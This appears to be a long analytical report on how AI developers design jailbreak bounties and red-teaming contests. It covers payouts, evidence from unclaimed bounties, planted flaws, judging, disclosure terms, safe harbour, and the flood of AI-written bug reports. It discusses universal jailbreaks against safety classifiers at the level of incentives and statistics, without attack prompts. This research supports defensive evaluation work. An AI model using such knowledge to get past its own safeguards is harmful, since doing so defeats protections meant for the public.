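For the last two systems, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks than for attacks that worked on fewer questions. It also gave people a small incentive to improve their answers, adding 5% for each additional answer with at least three quarters of an unguarded model's detail. In the 2024 trial, people had no reason to improve an answer once it had more than half that model's detail, and Sharma and colleagues suspected that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

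### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

OpenAI has run similar bounties for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information, with terms closer to all-or-nothing. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts. OpenAI announced the same two prizes for an earlier bounty on ChatGPT agent. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the list to five questions. If the questions were about as hard as before, this made the bounty considerably more attractive without raising OpenAI's cost per success.

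In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

| Bounty | Top payment | Payment for partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $15,000 | Rises with questions answered |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | $25,000 | $10,000 for using several prompts; smaller sums at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
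| OpenAI, from July 2026 | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Anthropic, permanent programme | $35,000 | Sliding scale for detail and accuracy |

A discretionary payment is a weak incentive because contestants can't count on it when deciding whether to keep searching. But it protects the sponsor from people who game the grader to collect partial credit.

Both companies choose participants from rolling applications and require them to sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI asks applicants about their affiliation and experience and requires them to already have a ChatGPT account. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current classifiers, and pays only for new jailbreaks.

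Even $50,000 is less than a third of the top payment Pogorelec reported for an ordinary security flaw, though few flaws qualify for it.

In July 2026 Anthropic also invited reports of jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities in its model Claude Fable 5, and published a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Basing payouts for partial success on a scale like this could be more sensible than basing them on a count of questions.

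However, Anthropic designed the scale to describe danger, and it would need changes before it could be used to set payouts. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero for how easily an attacker could obtain it, while one already circulating in public gets full marks. Paying by the total score would reward people for reporting jailbreaks that are already public and penalise the most difficult discoveries.

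### When nobody claims the bounty

An unclaimed bounty may mean that the defence is strong or that hardly anyone tried to break it. Suppose a sponsor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists. If the search had an 80% chance of finding one that exists, an unclaimed bounty should lower the sponsor's estimate to 17%. If the search had only a 10% chance, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

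The number of people invited is a poor measure of how much searching was done. In Anthropic's 2024 trial, fewer than half of those invited were active, even though the researchers required only 15 queries and three blocked attempts to count someone as active. Hours worked are a better measure, but the estimates are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours from usage logs, using 69 participants' own reports, which may be exaggerated, to decide how much working time each burst of activity represented. Their 90% interval ran from 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

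Query counts also need filtering, because free access to a model attracts people who want to use it for something other than red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users whose messages the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time.

Anthropic's earlier design yielded four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. At that rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the final version would have produced none about 32% of the time, so finding none, even in that many queries, is weak evidence that the final version is stronger. Serious breaks were more common, so their count is better evidence. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average, and would produce one or none only 12% of the time.

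The final version may well be stronger than these figures suggest, because participants by then had sample questions to practise on and larger rewards. But the calculation treats every query as an independent attempt. If a few able people sent most of the queries, as in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the effective sample is much smaller.

This is a practical argument for paying for partial success. Without such payments, people have little reason to report an attack that works on six questions out of eight, and the sponsor can't tell a near miss from no attempt. Time to discovery is less useful by itself because it leaves out everyone who failed. The person who found the only serious break in the final version reported 30 hours of work, but all participants together spent about 1,736 hours.

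Whether anyone reports a jailbreak also depends on who is searching and for how long. If Anthropic's public demonstration had ended after five days, it would have looked like a complete success for the defence. The two-stage classifier withstood nearly three times as many queries as the final version, and nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty then found several, though it took them substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty tests a defence only against the people it attracts, and these experts may have found the reward too small or had other reasons to work outside the programme.

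Developers still need to look for jailbreaks after pre-release testing finds none. Quartz (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 and its sister model before their launch, and that none found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. Within weeks, the company began inviting outside researchers to report jailbreaks in Fable 5.

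### Planting a flaw

A sponsor can check how hard people are searching by planting a flaw and seeing how many people report it. If a dozen people report the planted flaw and nobody reports a real one, at least a dozen people were looking. If nobody finds even the planted flaw, the lack of reports is little evidence that the target has no real flaws.

Anthropic's 2024 trial accidentally included something like this. A bug let a small amount of text through after the classifier had flagged it, and one report that exploited the bug looked at first like a universal jailbreak. This is modest evidence that someone was testing the system closely enough to benefit from a real weakness.

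Planted flaws can also increase searching, because even people who doubt that a real flaw exists can earn a reward. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, by Gersbach and colleagues, gives an example with two potential searchers, whose costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000 when converted to dollars. There is a 50% chance that the system has a real flaw, which would be worth $20,000 to the sponsor. Each searcher would find a real flaw half the time and a planted flaw every time. The sponsor can offer at most $5,000 in prizes.

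| | All $5,000 for the real flaw | About $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a person searches | $1,212 | $2,222 |
| Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Expected payout | $294 | $988 |
| Sponsor's expected gain | $882 | $1,111 |

The sponsor could get the same search without planting a flaw by offering about $9,400 for the real one, and the expected payout would still be $988. Planting a flaw does let the sponsor advertise a smaller maximum payment, which matters most when its budget is tight.

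One planted flaw is enough to encourage people to search. Adding flaws of different difficulty does not attract more people for the same prize money, because the easiest flaw always attracts the most. However, an easy flaw shows only that people took part. A sponsor who wants to know how deeply they searched also needs a harder flaw, even though it attracts fewer people.

Gersbach and colleagues suggest two further uses for planted flaws. Sponsors could first read the reports from people who also found the planted flaw, which would save time because fewer than a quarter of submissions to the major bounty platforms are valid. They could also plant a new flaw when interest in an old programme fades.

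Participants need a way to check that the sponsor is honest about what it planted. If the planted flaw pays less than a real one, a dishonest sponsor could claim that a genuine discovery was the planted flaw. If nobody finds the planted flaw, participants may wonder whether it ever existed. A notary could certify the flaw in advance, or the sponsor could publish a cryptographic commitment, which hides the flaw's description until the sponsor reveals it at the end and prevents the sponsor from changing it in the meantime. More advanced methods can prove from the start that a flaw exists without revealing where it is, but researchers developed them for conventional software, and applying them to an AI model would probably be much harder.

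An AI developer could plant a flaw fairly safely by weakening the safeguards around one harmless topic in a test copy of the model. The main difficulty is making the flaw realistic, because if finding it takes different skills from finding a universal jailbreak, the contest will attract and count people with the wrong skills.

### Prizes for judged reports

A fixed list of questions can't reveal flaws that nobody thought to ask about. To find them, a sponsor can ask for written reports and pay for the best ones. OpenAI did this in a $500,000 Kaggle challenge on gpt-oss-20b that drew more than 600 teams.

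However the prizes were split, 600 equally good teams could expect at most about $830 each. At $50 an hour, that pays for less than 17 hours of work by the whole team. A team that expected to be among the best had reason to do much more. Anthropic estimated total effort from its logs. OpenAI could not, because anyone can download gpt-oss-20b and test it on their own equipment, so OpenAI had no record of work that never led to a report.

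The 2024 challenge at DEF CON, which McGregor and colleagues helped to judge, defined a new flaw more precisely. Participants had to show that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a flaw its documentation did not mention. Judges could then check each report against the documentation instead of relying on their own sense of what was surprising. The institute could also use a successful report immediately to correct the documentation.

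This standard depends heavily on how the developer writes the documentation. If the documentation is sparse, well-known weaknesses count as discoveries. A broad warning that the model may produce harmful output could disqualify almost everything, and the sponsor would then save money but learn nothing. A fair contest should finalize the wording before it starts and treat a flaw as documented only if the developer has described roughly when it occurs and how often.

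Showing that a failure is systematic takes much more work than finding one bad answer. If a model fails on 3 of 10 similar prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. With 30 failures in 100, the range narrows to 21% to 40%. The second result is far more useful to a developer, but the entrant must design and check ten times as many tests. This helps explain why DEF CON's judges paid far more for systematic failures than for single examples.

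Judging also takes a lot of work. If three judges each spent two hours on each of 600 reports, judging would take 3,600 hours and cost $360,000 at $100 an hour. If one judge first checked each report for ten minutes and all three then fully reviewed only the best 60, it would take 460 hours and cost $46,000. But a quick check is most likely to reject the unusual reports that the sponsor set up the contest to find. Judges could estimate how often this happens by rereading a random sample of the rejected reports.

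Disagreement between judges also adds luck, which reduces effort in Lazear and Rosen's tournament model. Averaging the scores of four independent judges halves the error of a single judge's score. If judging were the only source of luck, moving from one judge to four would raise effort as much as doubling the prize gap. With $500,000 in prizes, the additional judges could easily cost less than doubling the gap.

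Clear criteria help entrants decide what to work on. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria improved submission quality. But the 2024 trial shows how people use a detailed scoring guide when a machine applies it. Human judges can refuse to reward a report that meets every criterion but is of no use to the sponsor, though the entrant may reasonably see this as changing the rules.

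Anthropic faced this problem in its public demonstration. All four successful entrants had passed the automated test on every question, but the $20,000 prize depended on whose jailbreak the company judged to be universal. It accepted one, called another borderline because the entrant had fed in parts of an answer, and rejected the other two. Most bounties for hard targets involve some judgement, and a sponsor can make its rulings easier to accept by publishing examples of borderline cases, and how it would rule on them, before anyone starts work.

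## Confidentiality, publication and legal protection

Some people enter red-teaming contests to build a reputation, which is difficult if they can't tell anyone what they found. A contest's disclosure terms are the rules on who may see, use or publish entrants' findings, and when. These terms change what a contest is worth to an entrant, so a sponsor should treat them as part of the reward.

### What secrecy costs an entrant

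Leaving enjoyment aside, a person has reason to enter when

q × V + P + A ≥ c + L.

Here q is the chance of winning a prize V, P is the expected value of being able to publish, and A is the value of any special access, such as the chance to study an unreleased model. On the other side, c is the time and money spent entering, and L is the expected loss from legal trouble or a closed account. L could be counted as part of c, but a sponsor can remove much of it with a written promise instead of money.

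Suppose a doctoral student would spend $3,000 worth of time pursuing a $25,000 bounty and has a 5% chance of winning it. The prize is worth $1,250 to the student on average. The student also has a 40% chance of finding something publishable, which would be worth $5,000 to their career, or $2,000 on average. If the terms allow publication, the student enters, since the combined $3,250 is more than the $3,000 worth of time. If the terms forbid it, the sponsor would have to raise the bounty to $60,000 or pay a $1,750 participation fee to attract the student.

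A security consultant with the same costs, a 15% chance of winning and no interest in publishing expects $3,750 from the bounty and enters whether or not the contest requires secrecy. Secrecy therefore affects who enters as well as how many.

Publication also benefits entrants who don't win. OpenAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (2025), the page for its gpt-oss-20b contest, lists 207 submissions and ten prizes of $50,000. The other 197 submissions won no money, but the entrants could still show their work to an employer or turn it into a paper. Winners benefit from publicity too. Holistic AI, whose clients include Unilever, announced its place among the ten winners in a press release that linked to its full entry.

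A sponsor that needs secrecy can restore some of the value of publication by releasing the names and rankings of successful entrants without their attacks. Access to models can also compensate entrants for lost publication. Kahn reports that participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements, and they may accept this because they get to test models without safeguards.

### The terms that sponsors set

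In its spring 2025 contest, Gray Swan required entrants to keep their submissions private until 30 days after the event ended. Such an embargo reduces the value of publishing only a little, unless someone else publishes the same idea first. But Gray Swan could also disqualify anyone who tried to identify the 22 anonymous models, and breaking an unnamed model is a weaker claim on a CV than breaking a well-known one.

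OpenAI's biology bounties are much stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) put all prompts, model answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI kept the same wording for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. When OpenAI announced the permanent programme in July, it gave no end date for the nondisclosure agreement. The higher reward may partly make up for these restrictions. In the student's case, doubling the bounty to $50,000 adds $1,250 to the expected prize, which is less than the $2,000 of lost publication value.

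The gpt-oss-20b contest was the most open of these. Entrants submitted their findings as private datasets, which became public at the deadline. It is less clear whether they had to let others reuse their work. OpenAI made open-source tools optional and only recommended a permissive licence for them. But Unit420's *GPT-OSS-20B Red-Teaming Submission* placed everything in the public domain, citing the competition's guidelines, so there may have been a stricter condition.

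The scoring encouraged openness. Entrants could earn up to 10 points for code quality, and a score of 5 required good documentation and a permissive licence. Full marks went to tools that others had widely adopted during the contest, so an entrant seeking them had to share a useful tool with rivals before the deadline while keeping the findings private.

| Contest | What entrants may publish | Who receives the attacks |
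|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Their attacks, 30 days after the end | The sponsoring developers and the UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | No prompts, answers or findings | OpenAI |
| Gray Swan's private arenas | Whatever the nondisclosure agreement allows | Presumably the developer that ordered the test |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contest | Their findings, after the deadline | OpenAI, the outside judges and then the public |

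The judges of the gpt-oss-20b contest included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so staff at a competing developer saw the entries early. Gray Swan told its entrants that it would not train its defences on their attacks. Some might otherwise have objected to supplying free material for its products, since Gray Swan sells AI security and more than 90% of the entrants earned nothing. The promise didn't cover the sponsoring developers, who backed the contest to obtain the attacks.

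### Sharing attacks during a contest

Gray Swan and OpenAI kept attacks private during their contests. A sponsor could instead show every entrant each attack as it arrives, so that others can improve on it. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this approach in a two-week programming contest on TopCoder. The task, from Harvard Medical School, was to write a fast and accurate program for annotating genetic sequences.

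The experiment randomly assigned 733 people to three groups. In the first, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the second, each submission was immediately visible to the whole group. The third group worked privately for a week and then shared everything. Participants could see scores only within their own group, and each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the group that shared immediately, half of this money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

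| | Shared at the end | Opened after a week | Shared at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Immediate sharing reduced effort but produced the best program. Active participants in the immediate-sharing group reported working an average of 10.0 hours, compared with 14.1 in the group that shared at the end. If the 60% who answered the survey were typical, the immediate-sharing group worked about half as many hours in total. Thirty of its 33 active participants saved work by reading each other's code, and they looked at an average of 34 submissions each.

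The evidence on entry is weaker. If the rules made no difference, a gap as large as 46 people against 33 would arise by chance about 11% of the time, though Boudreau and Lakhani found a clearer difference after adjusting for skill. The fall in submissions is much larger, but some people may have delayed submitting to keep their ideas from rivals. The experiment also had only one group under each rule, so a single brilliant early submission could have shaped the result. The group that opened after a week fell between the other two on most measures, which is somewhat reassuring. The open group also divided its prizes differently, so the experiment can't show how much of the fall in effort came from sharing alone.

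People can improve a program a little at a time, and they can do the same with a jailbreak that gets a model to answer six questions out of eight. Sharing could help a group turn a partial jailbreak like this into a universal one. But sharing seems like a poor way to find a wide range of jailbreaks, because people who could see each other's work tried fewer approaches and converged on the most promising ones.

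Sharing would also be expensive in a contest that pays for every break, since everyone could copy the first working attack and claim the money. The sponsor would have to pay only for new attacks, or reward people whose ideas others used, as Boudreau and Lakhani did. The safest way to try sharing seems to be opening the contest halfway through. In the experiment, this kept nearly all the entrants and approaches and gained about 40% of the improvement in the best score. The entrants should be people the sponsor trusts with working attacks.

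### Announcing or hiding success

A sponsor can keep the attacks private but announce when someone succeeds. Entrants then also learn from the lack of announcements. In the previous section's example, a searcher who thought there was a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak existed lowered that estimate to 44% after 100 hours without success. If the searcher also knows that nine equally good rivals have each failed for 100 hours, the estimate falls to 10%, and the searcher has little reason to continue.

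*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies when a sponsor should hide this information. The sponsor in the paper benefits from the first success but not from a second. In a simple version, two people can each spend up to two weeks looking for a flaw. There is an 80% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, a week's work finds it 75% of the time. Each week costs a searcher $1,500, and the prize is $10,000.

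If results are public and both contestants fail in the first week, each learns that the chance that the flaw exists has dropped to 20%. Another week costs $1,500, but it is then worth $938 to each of them if both try again and $1,500 if only one does. Neither gains by continuing, so both will probably give up.

If results are hidden, there is a 37.5% chance that the rival has already succeeded, in which case the flaw certainly exists. When the sponsor divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds, half of it is still available, and another week is worth $3,750. In the other 62.5% of cases, it is worth $938. The average is

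0.375 × $3,750 + 0.625 × $938 ≈ $1,992,

which is more than $1,500, so the searcher continues.

| Value of a second week after a failure | Results public, rival also failed | Results hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First to succeed takes the prize | $938 | $586 |
| Everyone who succeeds gets an equal share | $938 | $1,992 |

Hiding results without sharing the prize makes things worse, because a searcher worries that someone else has already won the money. Sharing the prize without hiding results doesn't help when both searchers have failed, and it may encourage people to look for a flaw the sponsor already knows about. Combining the two raises the chance of finding a flaw, if one exists, from 94% to 99.6%, and the sponsor still pays at most $10,000.

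This seems to conflict with Gersbach and colleagues' result that a single prize is best for finding one flaw. But in their model people decide only once whether to search, so nobody can become discouraged.

When there are more entrants and work is continuous, the best choice depends on how many successful entrants could share the prize before another day's work stopped being worthwhile. Let λ be the chance that a day's work succeeds if the flaw exists, w the prize, c the cost of a day's work and N the number of entrants.

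- If λw/N is greater than c, the sponsor should hide all results until the end and share the prize equally.
- If λw/2 is less than c, it should announce the first success at once and give that person everything.
- Between these cases, it should share the prize equally but make an announcement once a certain number of people have succeeded. That number is the largest n for which λw/n is at least c.

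For example, with a $50,000 prize and a 2% chance of success per day, λw is $1,000. If a day of work costs an entrant $200, the organizer should hide all successes when there are three entrants, but announce when five people have succeeded when there are 100. If a day costs $600, the first success should win the whole prize. Halac and colleagues prove this for equally able, risk-neutral entrants, in contests where an earlier success never earns less than a later one.

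The 2025 and April 2026 biology bounties paid only for the first universal jailbreak and required confidentiality from participants. Unless OpenAI told participants when someone had won, this combination of rules gave them the least reason to continue. Fear of coming second may have mattered little if they thought success very unlikely, but announcing a win would have had almost no downside for OpenAI.

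Hidden equal sharing rewards people for passing flaws to friends, a weakness the model leaves out. If two people have found a flaw and one of them tells a friend, that finder and the friend together collect two thirds of the prize, instead of the half the finder would have collected alone. The design is therefore better suited to a small group whose identities the sponsor has checked. At the end, the sponsor should also name everyone it paid, so that it can't keep part of the prize by inventing extra winners.

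*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the two-person version on 56 people in a laboratory in Alaska, most of them probably undergraduates. The participants drew chips from a bag that had an 80% chance of containing winning chips. The prize was $40, and each draw cost $6 in forgone money, the same proportions as in the example.

When a draw from a good bag had a 75% chance of winning, the rate of second attempts was 60 percentage points higher with hidden results and a shared prize than with public results and a single winner. At 25%, the model predicts that the public contest does better, but people tried again about equally often in both. At 75%, hiding results also increased second attempts when the first to succeed took the whole prize, although the model predicts no second attempts under that prize rule, whether or not results are hidden.

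People seem to have found seeing a rival fail more discouraging than wondering whether someone had already won the prize. If so, hiding results would be useful more often than the theory implies. However, participants always saw the hidden, shared contest before the other three. They could go back and change their answers, but the order may still have affected them. A second draw also takes no effort, unlike another week of red-teaming.

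### Legal risk and safe harbour

Contests often invite attacks that an AI company's ordinary terms of service forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms then prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and some researchers feared lawsuits.

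VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* quotes the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, as saying that the image-generation company Midjourney imposed three bans, which cost Southen nearly $300. The first came within eight hours of Southen investigating the system and posting the results.

A few hundred dollars is a serious expense for a hobbyist, but a researcher who depends on an account for other work could lose much more if it were banned. If a ban would cost the researcher $5,000 and they think it has a 10% chance of happening, their expected loss is $500. To offset that for someone with a 5% chance of winning, the sponsor would have to add $10,000 to the prize. A credible promise not to ban entrants would have the same effect and cost the sponsor very little.

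Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two kinds of protection. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from legal action if they work in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the company from suspending their accounts for the same work. Many researchers need both, because a company that promises not to sue them could still cut off their access to the model.

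One objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or nonprofit organisations approve researchers' accounts, or give people a transparent way to appeal after a suspension. Prior approval would screen people before they begin but could leave out those without the right connections. Anyone could appeal, but they may lose access while waiting for an answer. Neither option would require a company to ignore an attack that seemed to be causing real harm.

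The paper also describes how fear of punishment changes what people test. Some researchers may choose milder attacks, or study text when testing images or tools would reveal more. Others share their results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that legal risk could reduce coverage even among people who still take part.

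Clear contest rules remove much of the legal risk for entrants, because the sponsor has asked them to attack the system. The protection may not extend to someone who practises on an ordinary account first or continues after the deadline. An attack on an agent might also involve other companies' websites or tools, and the AI developer's promise doesn't bind those companies. The sponsor should therefore specify in the rules which accounts and systems entrants may use, and whom to contact if an automated safeguard blocks them.

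Since Longpre and colleagues described the situation in March 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened permanent bounty programmes for some of this work. Programmes that accept only selected applicants do less for independent researchers, and a nondisclosure agreement can still prevent an accepted applicant from telling the public about a flaw.

### How long findings should stay secret

Secrecy is easiest to justify when a published attack could help someone cause serious harm. For example, a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions would be dangerous if published while it still worked. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that break the most robust model often work on others too. A sponsor that publishes such an attack after repairing only its own model could expose its competitors' users, so it should warn other developers first.

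A fixed embargo is easy for entrants to understand, but 30 days may be too long for a flaw that a developer can fix with a new filter and too short for one that requires retraining a model. A better rule might allow publication once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, whichever comes first, with extensions only for the most dangerous findings. Without a final date, a sponsor could delay publication indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

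Delaying publication of a flaw has less value when the model is already public. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) points out that OpenAI can't withdraw gpt-oss-20b or force its users to adopt new safeguards. An embargo would give OpenAI time to improve its next model, but it wouldn't fix the copies people had already downloaded. Publishing a flaw helps attackers find it, but it also warns businesses that run the model, so they can add their own protections.

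The strongest objection to permanent secrecy is that outsiders can't judge what the sponsor did with the results. Weedon asks how OpenAI decides which risks to address and whether findings lead to real changes, and calls for a more detailed transparency report. Under a full nondisclosure agreement, participants can't answer these questions or correct a misleading account. A company could publicise only the bounties that nobody claimed.

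Secrecy also wastes effort. The gpt-oss-20b contest asked for flaws that nobody had reported, but Weedon notes that it was unclear what was already known. An entrant could spend weeks on a flaw that OpenAI's staff had already found. Publishing old findings would prevent some of this duplication, but it would also let people copy old attacks into the next contest. The organisers of LLMail-Inject blocked close paraphrases of known attacks to prevent such copying.

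A sponsor can often release findings in stages instead of publishing everything or nothing. It could report the number of serious breaks and the hours spent searching when the contest ends, since these figures are of little use to an attacker. Once developers have tested and repaired their models, it could describe the method but keep the exact wording of the most dangerous attacks private. An academic could then publish a paper on the method, and the public would know whether the model had withstood the contest.

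### Who turns down restrictive terms

There seems to be no study of who refuses to enter a contest because of its disclosure terms. Academics may refuse more often than consultants, because academics need publications and consultants are used to confidentiality. But some academics may accept secrecy in return for access, and some consultants may want a public success to attract clients. Online complaints about OpenAI's agreements don't show how many capable red-teamers stayed away.

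A company that runs a private bounty could report how many accepted applicants declined to sign the confidentiality agreement, and what kind of work they do. This would miss people who read the terms and never applied. To include them, a platform could randomly show potential entrants one of two offers, such as a $25,000 bounty with a 90-day embargo or a $50,000 bounty with permanent secrecy. Comparing the two groups by number of applicants, their backgrounds, and the breaks they later find would show whether the higher prize made up for the lost right to publish.

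## AI-written submissions and automated attackers

AI tools have made it much easier to claim a bounty or enter a contest. Someone with no training can use a chatbot to write a convincing report of a flaw in minutes, but the sponsor still has to find out whether the flaw is real. Most of the evidence on this problem comes from software bug bounties, where people have to check written reports.

### Why reports pile up

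Sending a report is worthwhile when

chance of payment × reward > cost of preparing the report.

If the reward is $500 and a report takes $200 worth of work, the sender needs at least a 40% chance of payment to break even. If an AI tool cuts the cost to $2, a 0.4% chance is enough. A sponsor who received only reports with a 0.4% chance of being valid would check an average of 250 for each valid one. At $50 per check, that comes to $12,500 to find one flaw that earns a $500 reward. Most reports have a better chance than that, but senders have no financial reason to consider the sponsor's checking costs.

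Some of the extra reports are useful. Intigriti, a bounty platform, estimates that about 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid. It thinks AI has not changed that share but lets the same person send five reports in the time that two used to take. On those figures, newcomers find valid flaws two and a half times as fast and the checking time per valid flaw stays the same, but the sponsor needs two and a half times as many hours of checking in total.

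Several platforms have reported much larger increases. In March 2026 Bugcrowd announced that its queues had grown by more than 334% in three weeks, not counting legitimate reports from traditional methods. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions to the company, which secures WordPress websites, had risen 453% since October 2025. Researchers now say that about 66% of their reports to Wordfence involve AI, up from 16% when the company began keeping track. Wordfence pays the same whether or not they used AI, so they have little reason to lie about it.

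Bugcrowd blamed beginners with AI agents and automated pipelines that send reports in bulk. It also traced some accounts to security firms that seemed to be sending thin reports under several names and training their own AI systems on Bugcrowd's verdicts. A lower bounty would do little to deter these firms, because they want the verdicts more than the money. Red-teaming contests that give instant verdicts offer the same kind of free training data to anyone building an automated attacker.

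### What the flood costs experts

If a queue becomes 4.3 times as long and reviewers work through it in order at the same pace, a one-week wait becomes more than four weeks. An expert who lives on bounties has to cover their living expenses during the longer wait, and may be working on a flaw that somebody else has already reported.

The expected reward falls too. Suppose an expert spends 20 hours on a finding that pays $4,000. With an 80% chance of reporting it first and a 95% chance that reviewers accept it, the expected pay is $152 an hour. If more rivals cut the chance of being first to 50% and hurried reviewing cuts the chance of acceptance to 85%, it falls to $85 an hour. Duplicates are a particular problem for open-source software. Lee (2026), HackerOne's head of operations, notes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that many researchers run AI scanners over the same public code.

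A platform can avoid long waits if it spends enough on checking reports. HackerOne received 2.3 times as many reports in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but in October it handled about 2.4 times as many as in the previous October. According to Lee, it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours that month. AI agents now process close to half of all reports by closing obvious spam, duplicates and other clear-cut cases. If the researcher comments on a closed report, a person reviews it. Lee reports that the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on these cases, though HackerOne has a commercial interest in that claim.

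AI contests vary in how exposed they are to bad submissions. Where a program confirms each break, a thousand bad attempts use little more than the sponsor's computing time. Contests that reward written reports or let entrants appeal to human judges have the same problem as bug bounties.

### Why curl stopped paying

The best-known bug bounty to close because of AI-written reports was run by curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In a talk reported by LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described several attempts to keep the bounty going. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty in January 2026 because it was receiving too many worthless reports.

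According to a Swedish news site quoted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A successful ban on AI would have blocked those reports along with the bad ones.

Ending the bounty removes the financial reason to send junk, but also the financial reason for a professional to spend a week on curl. Months earlier, Stenberg had written that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled researchers. The decision makes more sense for a small open-source project than for an AI developer, which can afford more reviewers and may have more to lose from a missed flaw. Other small programmes have made similar choices. According to the software company Splunk, Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI temporarily closed its public bounty.

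### Deposits, demonstrations, caps, gates and bans

Most platforms kept paying but made it harder to submit. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) collected the new rules in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. The rules differ greatly in whom they affect.

Cantina, a platform for testing blockchain software, asks for a deposit with each submission. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI work and returns it if the report is an honest mistake. In the $500 example, if the platform kept a $20 deposit after every bad report, a submission would need about a 4% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 0.4%. A careful expert pays the same deposit but nearly always gets it back.

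In May 2026, GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of every reported flaw. This makes checking easier, since a reviewer can run the demonstration instead of reasoning through the report. But it adds work for experts as well as newcomers, and it can exclude real flaws. The security company GitGuardian reported private keys that had leaked and earned nothing, because reviewers wanted proof that the company could have obtained only by attacking somebody's system. A red-teaming sponsor that demands proof of real harm would create the same problem.

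Submission caps mostly affect newcomers. Immunefi limits new accounts to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns money. If 15% of a newcomer's reports are valid, the chance of at least one valid report in the first ten is about 80%, so an honest beginner may get past the cap fairly soon. Code4rena bases its limits on each researcher's record of valid reports.

Rules based on past results can shut newcomers out completely. The Node.js project's programme on HackerOne blocks people who have no record on the platform. This rule barely affects established researchers, but it would have excluded people like the skilled newcomers who found many of the best bugs after Google raised its rewards. Sherlock lets anyone submit, but withholds payment until a researcher has enough valid reports and a high enough share of their reports are valid. Oyama and colleagues count this among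 the rules that also burden experts, because the share is calculated over an account's whole history.

Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that send reports in bulk in the hope that a few will pay. It reviews accounts after ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend them for 30 days. Anyone with ten invalid reports must also prove their identity before sending more, which addresses the problem that made curl's bans ineffective. Identity checks cost experts little money, but some experts need to stay anonymous, and others live in places where the checks don't work.

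A platform can also reward good records instead of punishing bad ones. Bugcrowd now gives faster review to researchers whose reports are consistently accurate. This shortens the wait for the people a sponsor least wants to lose. Newcomers can still submit, but they may wait longer because the same reviewers handle both queues.

### When discouraging experts costs more than it saves

Oyama and colleagues built a model of what happens when such rules also burden experts. A sponsor posts a bounty for a serious software flaw. Experts and criminals race to find it, and the sponsor suffers a loss if a criminal gets there first. Each expert decides whether to join and then how hard to search. Experts keep joining until

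expected reward − cost of searching = participation cost.

The participation cost stands for deposits, demonstrations and similar burdens. As the pool of experts grows, each one is less likely to be first, so the left side shrinks. With a higher participation cost, experts stop entering at a smaller pool size. Criminals never use the platform, so they avoid these burdens.

In the base case, the participation cost rises by 36% while the bounty stays the same. The paper's figures, in arbitrary units, imply these changes.

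| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participation cost | 0.1285 | 0.1750 |
| Experts who take part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
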